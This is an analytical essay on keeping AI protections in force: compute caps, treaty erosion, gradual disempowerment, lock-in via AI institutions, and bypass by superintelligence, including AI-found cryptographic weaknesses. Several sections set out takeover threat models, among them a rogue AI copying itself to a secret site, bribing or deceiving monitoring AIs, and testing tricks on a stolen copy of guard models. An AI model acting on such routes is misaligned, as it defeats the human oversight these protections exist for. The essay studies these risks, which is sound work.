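Pacing can also concentrate power. This needn't be a big problem within a country, where a regulator can approve AI systems without building them, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. But the world has no neutral regulator. If the United States had to prove to an international body that its next AI was safe, it might have to reveal its best methods to officials who could pass them to China. Carlsmith fears that this will push governments towards a single shared AI project, or towards letting one country enforce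 the rules by military force. Whoever controlled the project or the enforcement could become very hard to remove.

A race can also concentrate power, by giving one company or country a superintelligence before anyone else has one. Governments could reduce the danger of concentrated power by dividing oversight among several bodies, publishing decisions and making the rules expire unless renewed. A simple limit on compute should carry less of this risk than having officials judge each new AI, because inspectors can check the limit without learning how the AI works.

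Slowing down may also cause careful developers to lose ground to careless ones. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the objection that safety advocates would mostly slow progress in the United States, and so help others to win. An agreement that froze every country in place would avoid this, but Plan A makes algorithms public and lets China add chips faster than the United States. According to Forethought, the United States would start with about ten times China's share of the world's compute and have less than twice China's share by 2040. If the deal then failed, China would be much better placed to win the race.

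Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger from misaligned AI far more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance, but it would prefer a version that better preserved the present balance. That may be hard to negotiate, because one of the reasons given in Plan A for China to sign is that China is losing the race.

The last cost of a slowdown is the risk that progress stored up during it will be released all at once. Forethought warns that Plan A would create this risk. Plan A holds back software, but the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Researchers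 would also have published algorithms that were too dangerous to use, and anyone who broke the agreement could start using them immediately.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a slowdown. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds very little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and kept the risk at 10%, the stockpiled chips could increase the risk substantially.

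Plan A would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheat's data centres. Forethought doubts that this would work. An intelligence explosion that takes a day could finish before inspectors noticed it, or the cheat could copy its model to a secret site before the attack came. The other country might also decide not to attack, because the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. The cheat could then rebuild quickly unless the attack also destroyed its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. A president who hesitated for a few days might act too late. Forethought suggests handing the decision to very reliable AI as the stockpile grows, but this would mean trusting AI to start something close to a war.

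Another way is to limit the growth of compute. Governments could ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. One person who spent months working on Plan A argues, in the discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, that heavy limits on compute could often gain 15 to 30 years without trying to stop progress in software. A sudden collapse of the agreement would then be less dangerous. But better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AI that improves through software may come to reason in ways that people can't read, which would make it harder to check.

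Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software, because people could change their minds later. If AI's reasoning became too hard to follow, governments could allow more data centres. Demolishing data centres that people had come to depend on would be much harder.

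## Erosion: how protections weaken over time

A limit on compute can become too loose even if every company obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to train better AI with the same chips. This is one form of erosion, the gradual weakening of a protection. An eroding protection can fail without an attack or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Neglect is the simplest cause of erosion. In 2006 California began buying mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million masks to prepare for a pandemic. In 2011 the state stopped paying to maintain them, which saved about $6 million a year, and it had given much of the equipment away by the time COVID-19 arrived. Steady funding would have prevented this, but it does much less against other causes of erosion, such as improving algorithms or a government that wants to leave a treaty.

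### A fixed cap and better algorithms

Suppose governments limit every training run to C FLOP, and researchers find methods that get g times as much out of each FLOP every year. After t years, a run at the limit is worth as much as this many FLOP would have been at the start:

C × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a training run at a fixed compute cap can achieve after five years what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. Under MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a legal run after five years could therefore match a run using about twelve times GPT-4's training compute and the methods available when the treaty began.

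To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to cut it by two-thirds every year, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored could reach that limit in three days, compared with two years for the original cap. Hidden chips would likewise become more useful. Astral Codex Ten predicts that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other will no longer be able to make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

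*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of g. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025.

An experiment on small models gives a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of the public training recipes and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Their result also means that a treaty banning only research on algorithms would not restrict data work, the larger source of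 progress.

At the other extreme, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies.

| Estimate | Gain per year (g) | Worth of a fixed cap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 24 times the original |
| Epoch AI | 2.8 | 181 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 243 times |
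| Amodei's guess | 4 | 1,024 times |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10 | 100,000 times |

The higher estimates may not apply under a cap. Some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of the measured gain comes from companies using more compute each year. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson shows a yearly gain falling from about 3 to 2.5 when compute stays fixed. Davidson considers this correction small, which is true for a single year, but over five years it reduces the multiplier from 243 to 98. A cap would also leave researchers with less compute for experiments, while AI that does research would raise the yearly gain. A yearly gain of two to four seems a reasonable guess, and even a gain of two would make a cap 32 times looser in five years.

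### What OpenAI's training record adds

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code.

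In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Six months of progress at the new rate would have taken three and a half years at the old one.

The figure of 7.1 compares two speeds and is not an estimate of g, since loss falls when companies use more compute as well as when they find better methods. The old rate may also have been unusually low. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the company's progress came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve partly reflects how OpenAI measured it.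 Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an ordinary explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used chips it already had. If this is right, the record is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it is still bad news for a cap. Researchers could go on making discoveries under a cap for years without using them, and then loosen it suddenly by applying them all together. Governments that lowered the limit by the same fraction each year would be caught out.

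Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to monitor AI. Better algorithms wouldn't loosen such a limit, because they would only let a company reach it with less compute. But loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

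Companies could also cheat to get around a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think the limit would do some good as part of a larger set of rules.

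The better remedy is to slow the research that makes caps less restrictive. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, with auditors checking the figures. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it began in January 2027, which they say is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would add a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, because its benefits would last longer.

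### How agreements end

Even a cap that governments update every year depends on them staying in the agreement. Astral Codex Ten presents arms control as the clearest precedent, citing New START and the Iran nuclear deal.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 and blamed American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

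Under the nuclear deal that took effect in January 2016, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%.

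Russia left one agreement over a war, and the United States left the other after an election. Neither agreement ended because inspectors caught somebody cheating, so better verification would probably not have saved them. An AI agreement between the United States and China could similarly end over Taiwan, even if its inspectors counted chips accurately.

The nuclear record is better than these endings suggest. New START replaced START I, which was in force from 1994 to 2009, so the two countries had legal limits on their largest weapons for about 30 years, with a gap of only 14 months. The AI Futures Project estimates a 50% chance that Plan A's agreement collapses or badly weakens by 2040, or about 6% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have about a 1% chance of lasting until 2100. Pacing of this kind can plausibly last a decade, but not the rest of the century.

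### Safe AI in too many hands

Suppose instead that people solve alignment, in the sense that AI does what its owner tells it to. Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that this could still end in disaster.

Herd expects the first powerful AIs to follow orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and because obedience seems easier to build than good values. The first group to have such an AI could use it to stop everyone else from building one. But if AI improves fairly slowly, the group would have to sabotage other projects, and the sabotage might fail or start a nuclear war, so the group may not try. More and more groups would then get AI that can improve itself. Eventually somebody would order their AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, make itself far more intelligent and take over.

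Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. The situation also favours ruthless people, because a decent person would hesitate to order an AI to build a secret army.

The risk depends heavily on how many groups control such an AI. Suppose each group has a 1% chance every year of giving the order. With nine groups, as many as there are countries with nuclear weapons, the chance that at least one gives it is about 9% a year. With 100 groups it is 63%. Hardened software and stored masks would work as well as before, but they would have to withstand more attempts each year. Herd thinks people could survive for a while if a handful of governments controlled all the AIs.

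One commenter objects that if the first attacker can defeat everyone, the first group to have such an AI could also have stopped the others. Herd replies that the group could have, but only by violence that decent people put off until someone worse acts. After this discussion, Herd became more hopeful that the first people to consult a superhuman AI would see the danger, declare a moratorium and share the benefits widely.

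Herd's argument holds only if a secret project can win from a small start. Inspectors could look for the chips, power and machinery such a project would need. A company could also train its AI to refuse an order to take over. Neither precaution would help much once a ruthless group had its own copy of the model and enough chips to retrain it.

### When governments no longer need people

Laws and regulators could also weaken without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions can more easily ignore people. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that earn their money with AI can pay for lobbying and media that favour giving AI still more work. Even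 if each step looks sensible and no AI seizes power, people could permanently lose the ability to influence how the world is run.

Protections could weaken if governments came to depend on AI companies for tax revenue. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If most of a government's revenue came from a few AI companies instead, it would have a strong reason to be lenient with them and little financial reason to listen to people who had lost their jobs. Those companies' taxes would also fund the salaries of the officials responsible for stopping a dangerous training run.

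In Plan A, every citizen gets a share of the new wealth. Astral Codex Ten puts this share at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That would make people rich, but it wouldn't restore the power they have now, because without jobs they couldn't strike.

People whose work AI has replaced could still vote, and that may be worth a lot. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are often less accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people should strengthen elections, courts and rights before AI replaces most workers. The evidence is limited, though, because Norway still needs its people to staff its army, police and ministries, while a government with AI soldiers and officials would not.

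### Competition against restraint

Competition can weaken restraint even among people who want to be careful. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI improves, companies that keep people in charge of decisions will find it harder to compete. For example, a company where a person takes a day to check a plan is at a serious disadvantage against a rival whose AI makes and carries out a plan in an hour.

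Redwood Research considers how much the work of keeping AI trustworthy could slow progress. The effect could be negligible, or safety could take ten times as much effort as making AI more capable. If the two took equal effort, a careful company would improve its AI at roughly half the speed of a rival that ignored safety. Redwood expects the slowdown to shrink eventually, because safety research should benefit more than capability research from cheap AI labour. The danger is greatest before then, when a company that does the safety work can lose its lead.

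In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon (2025) extends this worry to whole civilisations. Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, grants most of what an optimist could want. AI improves smoothly, early experiments predict fairly well how stronger AI will behave, and superintelligence turns out to be somewhat kind. People keep AI under control at first and use it to build defences that detect and stop attempted intelligence explosions. But nobody fully solves alignment. From there the argument has six premises, several of them taken from the economist Robin Hanson:

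1. No worldwide halt happens, and no single authority emerges.
2. Digital minds are easy to copy and change.
3. At least one line of them tries to spread as fast as it can.
4. The unused resources of the solar system run out.
5. Whichever minds take the most resources make the most copies, and the copies inherit their habits.
6. All of this happens hundreds or thousands of times faster than human affairs.

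Raemon concludes that most ordinary humans would die, or have to become something no longer human, within 10 to 80 years, and thinks 80 is unrealistically long. Early AIs might agree to leave Earth alone, but their successors would have to keep choosing to do so while other AIs gained by breaking the agreement. Raemon compares this to empires that took land from weaker peoples, even though the empires were made up of ordinary humans with ordinary morals.

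One such line might be enough. For example, suppose that one AI in a million seeks to expand, and that such AIs double in number every month while all the others double every two months. If nobody stopped them, the expansionist AIs would match the others in number after about 40 months.

Other people on LessWrong favour muddling through, dealing with each problem as it appears. One commenter imagines somebody in 1712 who sees an early steam engine and wants to make sure it turns out well. That person might foresee trains and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan for a permanently good future would certainly have failed and might have done great harm. The commenter also fears that any authority powerful enough to prevent Raemon's outcome would be an inescapable tyranny. On this view, muddling through isn't safe either, but nobody can see a better alternative.

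Raemon accepts much of this and admits to having no plan that avoids muddling entirely. But Raemon thinks people can still rule out some futures in advance, and that muddling has to lead to permanent safeguards before control of the solar system passes to AIs that care about nothing humans value. If AIs think a thousand times faster than people, a year's delay gives them the equivalent of a thousand years to change.

 

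The premises about competition are plausible, but the argument depends most on the assumption that no authority exists. If a lasting agreement or a coalition of AIs could police the solar system, it could stop the expansionists while they were still rare. Raemon agrees that this would solve the problem if it happened early enough. Restraint can also be an advantage, since groups that keep their promises can trade and share defences instead of guarding against one another.

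### Using AI to make protections last

The premise that copies gradually change is also open to doubt, because computers can copy a mind exactly. Building on this, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI at about human level would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of aims unchanged, and to build institutions that competently pursue those aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

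Human institutions drift because their leaders die, their successors want different things, and later generations reinterpret the founders' words. An AI institution could avoid all three. It could store the minds of its founding AIs and consult them whenever a rule was unclear. It could reset its working AIs to the stored version before their aims had time to change, test them constantly for loyalty, and keep copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all.

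Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies of its aims, each with a 1% chance of damage in a year, and repairs them every year by majority vote. If the faults are independent, the chance that most copies are damaged in the same year is less than one in two billion, so the chance of losing the original aims within a million years is about 0.04%. Copying doesn't protect against a flaw in every copy from the start, or against a rival strong enough to destroy the institution. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume that the institution's AIs are aligned with its aims and that no outside power can overthrow it.

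Such an institution could resist most kinds of erosion. It could lower a compute cap whenever algorithms improved, stay in a treaty after an election, and watch for secret factories without getting tired or taking bribes. It would keep protecting people even without their taxes. It could also supply the authority missing from Raemon's scenario.

Plan A's eventual handover of nuclear weapons to AI is an example of this. Astral Codex Ten explains that by then the main remaining dangers, such as a broken agreement or a nuclear war, would come from people. If a president tried to stage a coup and launch nuclear missiles, the AI controlling them would refuse.

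### The price of permanence

If nobody can weaken an institution, nobody can correct it either. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and put that clause beyond amendment until then. Congress could ban the trade in 1808 because the protection had an end date. If an AI institution had been set up in 1787 to enforce that clause permanently, it might still be preventing a ban today.

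An end date lets a treaty's protections lapse, as New START's did. An AI-enforced treaty that is hard to amend locks in its mistakes, but a reckless government could persuade people to abolish one that is easy to amend. A sensible compromise is to make only a few narrow rules hard to change, such as a ban on secret attempts at an intelligence explosion. Redwood Research similarly wants AIs to deal with urgent dangers while people keep control of long-term questions about values.

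Handing authority to AI also removes much of the reason for having protections, which are supposed to help even if direct alignment transfer fails. An AI that controls missiles and enforces a treaty helps only if it is aligned, so a single hidden flaw in its aims could cause both alignment transfer and the protections to fail.

Redwood Research thinks that if the first AIs given authority are trustworthy and wise enough, they should make their successors more so. It gives such AIs perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they have about a month's lead over rivals. But it is unsure how easily people could build AIs that are trustworthy and wise enough to begin with, and it warns that handing over authority in a rush would be extremely risky.

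Erosion creates pressure to hand over authority to AI early. Suppose an agreement has a 6% chance of collapsing each year and a third of collapses lead to catastrophe, so each year of human control adds about two percentage points of risk. Suppose also that the AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned, and that research halves that chance every three years. The total risk would be lowest if people handed over authority after about five years, when the AI would still have nearly a 10% chance of being misaligned. A more durable agreement would let them wait longer and hand over authority more safely.

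The handover might happen more than once. If other AIs keep improving, the AI that enforces the rules has to improve too, and each new version has to keep the aims of the last. If each upgrade had a 99% chance of preserving those aims, the chance that they survived 50 upgrades would be about 61%.

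## Bypass: what a jump in capability does to protections that are still intact

Bypass happens when an opponent defeats an intact protection by using abilities the protection's designers did not plan for. Even a treaty that every country keeps, or an AI institution whose aims never change, can fail this way.

A national stockpile of face masks can fail through erosion or bypass. It erodes if the government stops paying for the warehouse and the rubber perishes. An attacker bypasses it by releasing a disease that mosquitoes carry, which masks don't stop even in perfect condition. Steady funding prevents erosion but not bypass, and an inspector who visited the warehouse the day before the attack would have found nothing wrong.

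### Why intact defences might not hold

The argument for bypass is that people can build protections only against routes they foresee, and a superintelligence could find others. It could also act faster than institutions respond, and it could trick, take over or make deals with the AIs that run the defences.

Unforeseen routes are central to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster that MIRI hosts. Yudkowsky complains that nobody has a "Textbook From The Future" containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through an S-shaped function called a sigmoid. Much later, researchers adopted the ReLU, a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero and often works better. Yudkowsky worries that alignment researchers will be missing ideas like this when they need them. Defenders have the same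 problem, because there may be attacks as simple as the ReLU that nobody has thought of.

*AGI Ruin* also sketches an attack in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the products, which self-assemble into microscopic machines. Yudkowsky offers this plan only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Suppliers could screen for such orders, but that would not stop the superintelligence from using whatever other plan it preferred.

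MIRI adds in *The Problem* that people could anticipate a hundred lines of attack and still miss most of the possible ones. A superintelligence could prepare many at once and would need only one to work. If it had 20 unforeseen lines of attack, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 64%. With 50, it would be 92%. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't get the AI caught, so good detection would weaken the argument.

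In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare humanity to Aztecs meeting Spanish invaders, whose guns they had no way to anticipate. The history better supports another part of the argument. Cortés landed with only several hundred soldiers, and their guns were slow and few. He won largely because smallpox killed a large part of the population and because tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs fought on his side. These alliances mattered more than any weapon that was new to the Aztecs.

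A superintelligence might look for allies among the AIs that guard power grids and data centres. *AGI Ruin* argues that people can't keep very capable AIs in check by setting them against one another, because such AIs could work out which bargains the others would keep by reasoning about their code. For instance, a superintelligence might offer the AI monitoring a data centre a share of its future resources in return for ignoring one alarm. The offer would tempt the monitor only if it wanted something its owners wouldn't give it. A loyal monitor would reject the offer, but the superintelligence could still deceive it.

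*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) illustrates speed by imagining a data centre full of geniuses who think 100 times as fast as people. Within a few years they might invent technology that would otherwise have arrived around 2050. Clymer pictures a scene from the television series *Black Mirror* in which robot bees kill people indoors. The doors and windows are sound, but they were not designed to keep out robot bees, which break the windows and slip through cracks in the doors.

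MIRI treats 10,000 times human speed as a minimum for superintelligence. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In those 35 seconds, an AI running at 100 times human speed could do about an hour of human thinking, and one running at 10,000 times could do about four days. In the 71 days between the first working attack on PHP and the public patch, it could do about 19 years of thinking at the lower speed and more than 1,900 years at the higher one.

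### A false assumption about hard problems

Encryption is a good place to test whether AI finds attacks that experts have missed. Cryptographers publish their designs and invite one another to break them, often for decades, so few protections have been tested as thoroughly. If AI can still find new attacks on encryption, it can probably find them in fields where people have looked less hard.

The broadest surprise concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. The solver gets a list of conditions, each about three of n true-or-false variables, and must find out whether any combination of values satisfies them all. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method needs exponential time in the worst case, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is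 False*).

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted this. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation by a Claude model, with a proof formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In both algorithms, the exponent grows more slowly than n.

Theorists had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for about 25 years to argue that many other problems were hard. All those arguments now rest on a false premise. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input that large.

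The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve). *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation provides no practical shortcut for every difficult problem. The refutation showed that experts had been wrong about a limit, but it did not give anyone an attack.

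### Two kinds of lattice

Anthropic's results of 30 November were closer to a working defence. Large enough quantum computers, if people can build them, will break much of today's encryption. Many of the intended replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking this encryption requires solving problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Structured lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes encryption faster and keys smaller but may give attackers more to exploit than unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern.

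An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that uses this pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the algorithm's running time grows quasi-polynomially with the size n of each structured component, far more slowly than people had believed possible. As a simplified comparison, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the work by 2^1024 for an attack that takes 2^n steps, but by only about two million for one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps.

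That overturned a belief about how security grows with size, but did not break the standards in use. Those standards keep n fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding components, which still makes the new attack much harder. According to CIRG, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest standard sizes. It is much slower than older attacks, which were already infeasible. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, but says experts should reassess the strength of the keys.

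NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But it told organisations to move to those standards faster.

Some of Anthropic's other results helped the defenders. The company reported no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no improved attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. It also proved results that strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that these systems are secure. But it expects the structured-lattice attack to improve soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It also mentions attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks appeared within about five weeks of the refutation, which had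 no practical use of its own.

### The findings nobody has published

The third case comes closest to a real bypass. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum encryption.

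Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect the post-quantum standards. A bank could have installed every patch and guarded its keys perfectly and still have had them.

Neither company named the affected systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may let ordinary computers attack a common kind of encryption that uses 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even when an attack is far too slow to be practical. Soghoian notes that NIST's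 statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice research. Outsiders can't tell how serious the bypass is without knowing which systems are weak and how much computing an attack would take.

Together, the three cases strongly support the claim that builders fail to foresee some routes. They give weaker support to the claim that a more capable AI will find routes it can use, because two of the discoveries are useless against real systems and outsiders cannot judge the third.

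As far as the public knows, defenders also had the advantage of learning of all these results first. Anthropic showed its lattice papers to cryptographers two weeks before publishing them, and both companies reported the unpublished weaknesses to the government. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about those weaknesses, a question only people with access to secret information can answer. Another government could also have found them and said nothing. These models were working for their developers, whereas a rogue AI that made the same discovery would have strong reason to hide it.

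Defenders could lose this advantage by discouraging the search. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA proposed rules for the companies' future cryptographic research, including security clearances and a first look at findings. Soghoian argues that stopping such research would be unwise and wouldn't work, since developers elsewhere would continue.

### Rebuilding between jumps

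One answer to the bypass argument is that superintelligence won't appear all at once. If capability rises in steps, people can use each generation of AI to find and repair weaknesses before the next generation can exploit them, so defenders would never have to face a superintelligence with the defences of 2026.

Cryptography provides some evidence of jumps in capability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. By December, unreleased models had found weaknesses in systems that protect the internet. The July results were a warning, but they came less than five months earlier.

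Five months is too short for most organisations to replace their encryption. CyberScoop reports that before the December findings, older methods such as RSA were due to be formally retired by 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. So even two rich companies that know exactly what is wrong may need about six months. New encryption also can't protect messages a spy has already copied, because the spy can keep them until an attack on the old encryption works.

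Defenders can prepare to replace protections faster. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes how to build systems that keep running while their encryption is changed. CIRG recommends this and combining two methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

The time between generations of AI depends on whether AI's growth is gradual or sudden. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a definition that many people still use, in which growth is gradual, or a "slow takeoff", if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI should exist, and already be widely used, before the powerful version does.

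But growth can meet this definition and still be too fast for defenders. If the economy doubled in four years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the next doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them would fit into the following four years. If replacing an encryption system took six months, the economy would soon be doubling in less time than that.

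Those who expect sudden growth point to AI that does AI research. Cotra and Clymer both think it plausible that vastly superhuman AI could follow automated AI research by a year. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss makes short gaps somewhat more likely. If four generations of AI arrived in a year, defenders would have three months for each. That is long enough for software that updates itself, but too short for new encryption across the internet or a new vaccine.

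Rebuilding a protection fails if it takes longer than the next generation of AI takes to arrive. It can also fail when AI progress is slower, if the newest model is the attacker. Giving defenders early access to a model keeps them ahead of thieves and rival companies, but it gives them no lead over a misaligned model that finds a way around the protection first, and the AI reviewing that model's work would be a generation behind.

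### Outnumbering a stronger AI

Another hope is that many trusted AIs could contain a few stronger ones, much as a police force can catch a criminal who is cleverer than any of its officers. The trusted AIs would control most of the world's chips, watch its networks and have the help of governments. They would also offset much of a superintelligence's speed advantage over people, if they could block an attack without waiting for a minister's approval.

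In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published two laws that describe how numbers can make up for quality in battle. If soldiers fight one against one, an army's strength is its number of soldiers multiplied by their individual effectiveness. If everyone can fire at everyone, its strength is the square of that number multiplied by their individual effectiveness. Suppose a million trusted AIs face 1,000 copies of a rogue AI. To win, each rogue copy must be more than 1,000 times as effective as a trusted AI under the first law, and more than a million times as effective under the second.

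The laws behind those high thresholds describe armies that know what fighting looks like. Numbers help much less when it is hard to see what the opponent is doing. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had a day to decide. Strong young players advised them, and they made the game close and difficult for Kasparov, but they lost after 62 moves. More voters would hardly have helped if they had not known the rules by which Kasparov could win.

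Betrayal is a bigger problem. If each guard independently has a 0.5% chance of accepting a corrupt offer, a superintelligence would on average get 199 refusals before its first acceptance. Any of those refusals could raise the alarm, so having many guards would make bribery very risky. But if the guards are copies of one model, a superintelligence that stole a copy could privately test offers and tricks on it, a million if necessary, until one worked, then use that one on all the guards at once.

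Containment therefore fails when a jump in capability lets the stronger AI predict how the guards will respond, or act in ways they can't recognise as an attack. That could happen long before it is 1,000 times as effective in a straightforward fight. Using several unrelated models as guards would raise the threshold, and so would letting them cut off a suspicious system before they understand what it is doing.

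### What no intelligence can do

Physical and mathematical limits apply to a superintelligence too. In a 2023 online discussion, *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, Cloudflare cryptographer Bas Westerbaan wrote that cryptographers have misjudged problems before because they didn't know of some trick. But a much faster way to solve a given problem may not exist, Westerbaan wrote, in which case "even future AI won't make a difference".

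In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that an encrypted message reveals nothing about its contents except their length if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and used only once. No amount of intelligence can break this encryption, but a superintelligence could still steal the key or persuade the recipient to read the message aloud.

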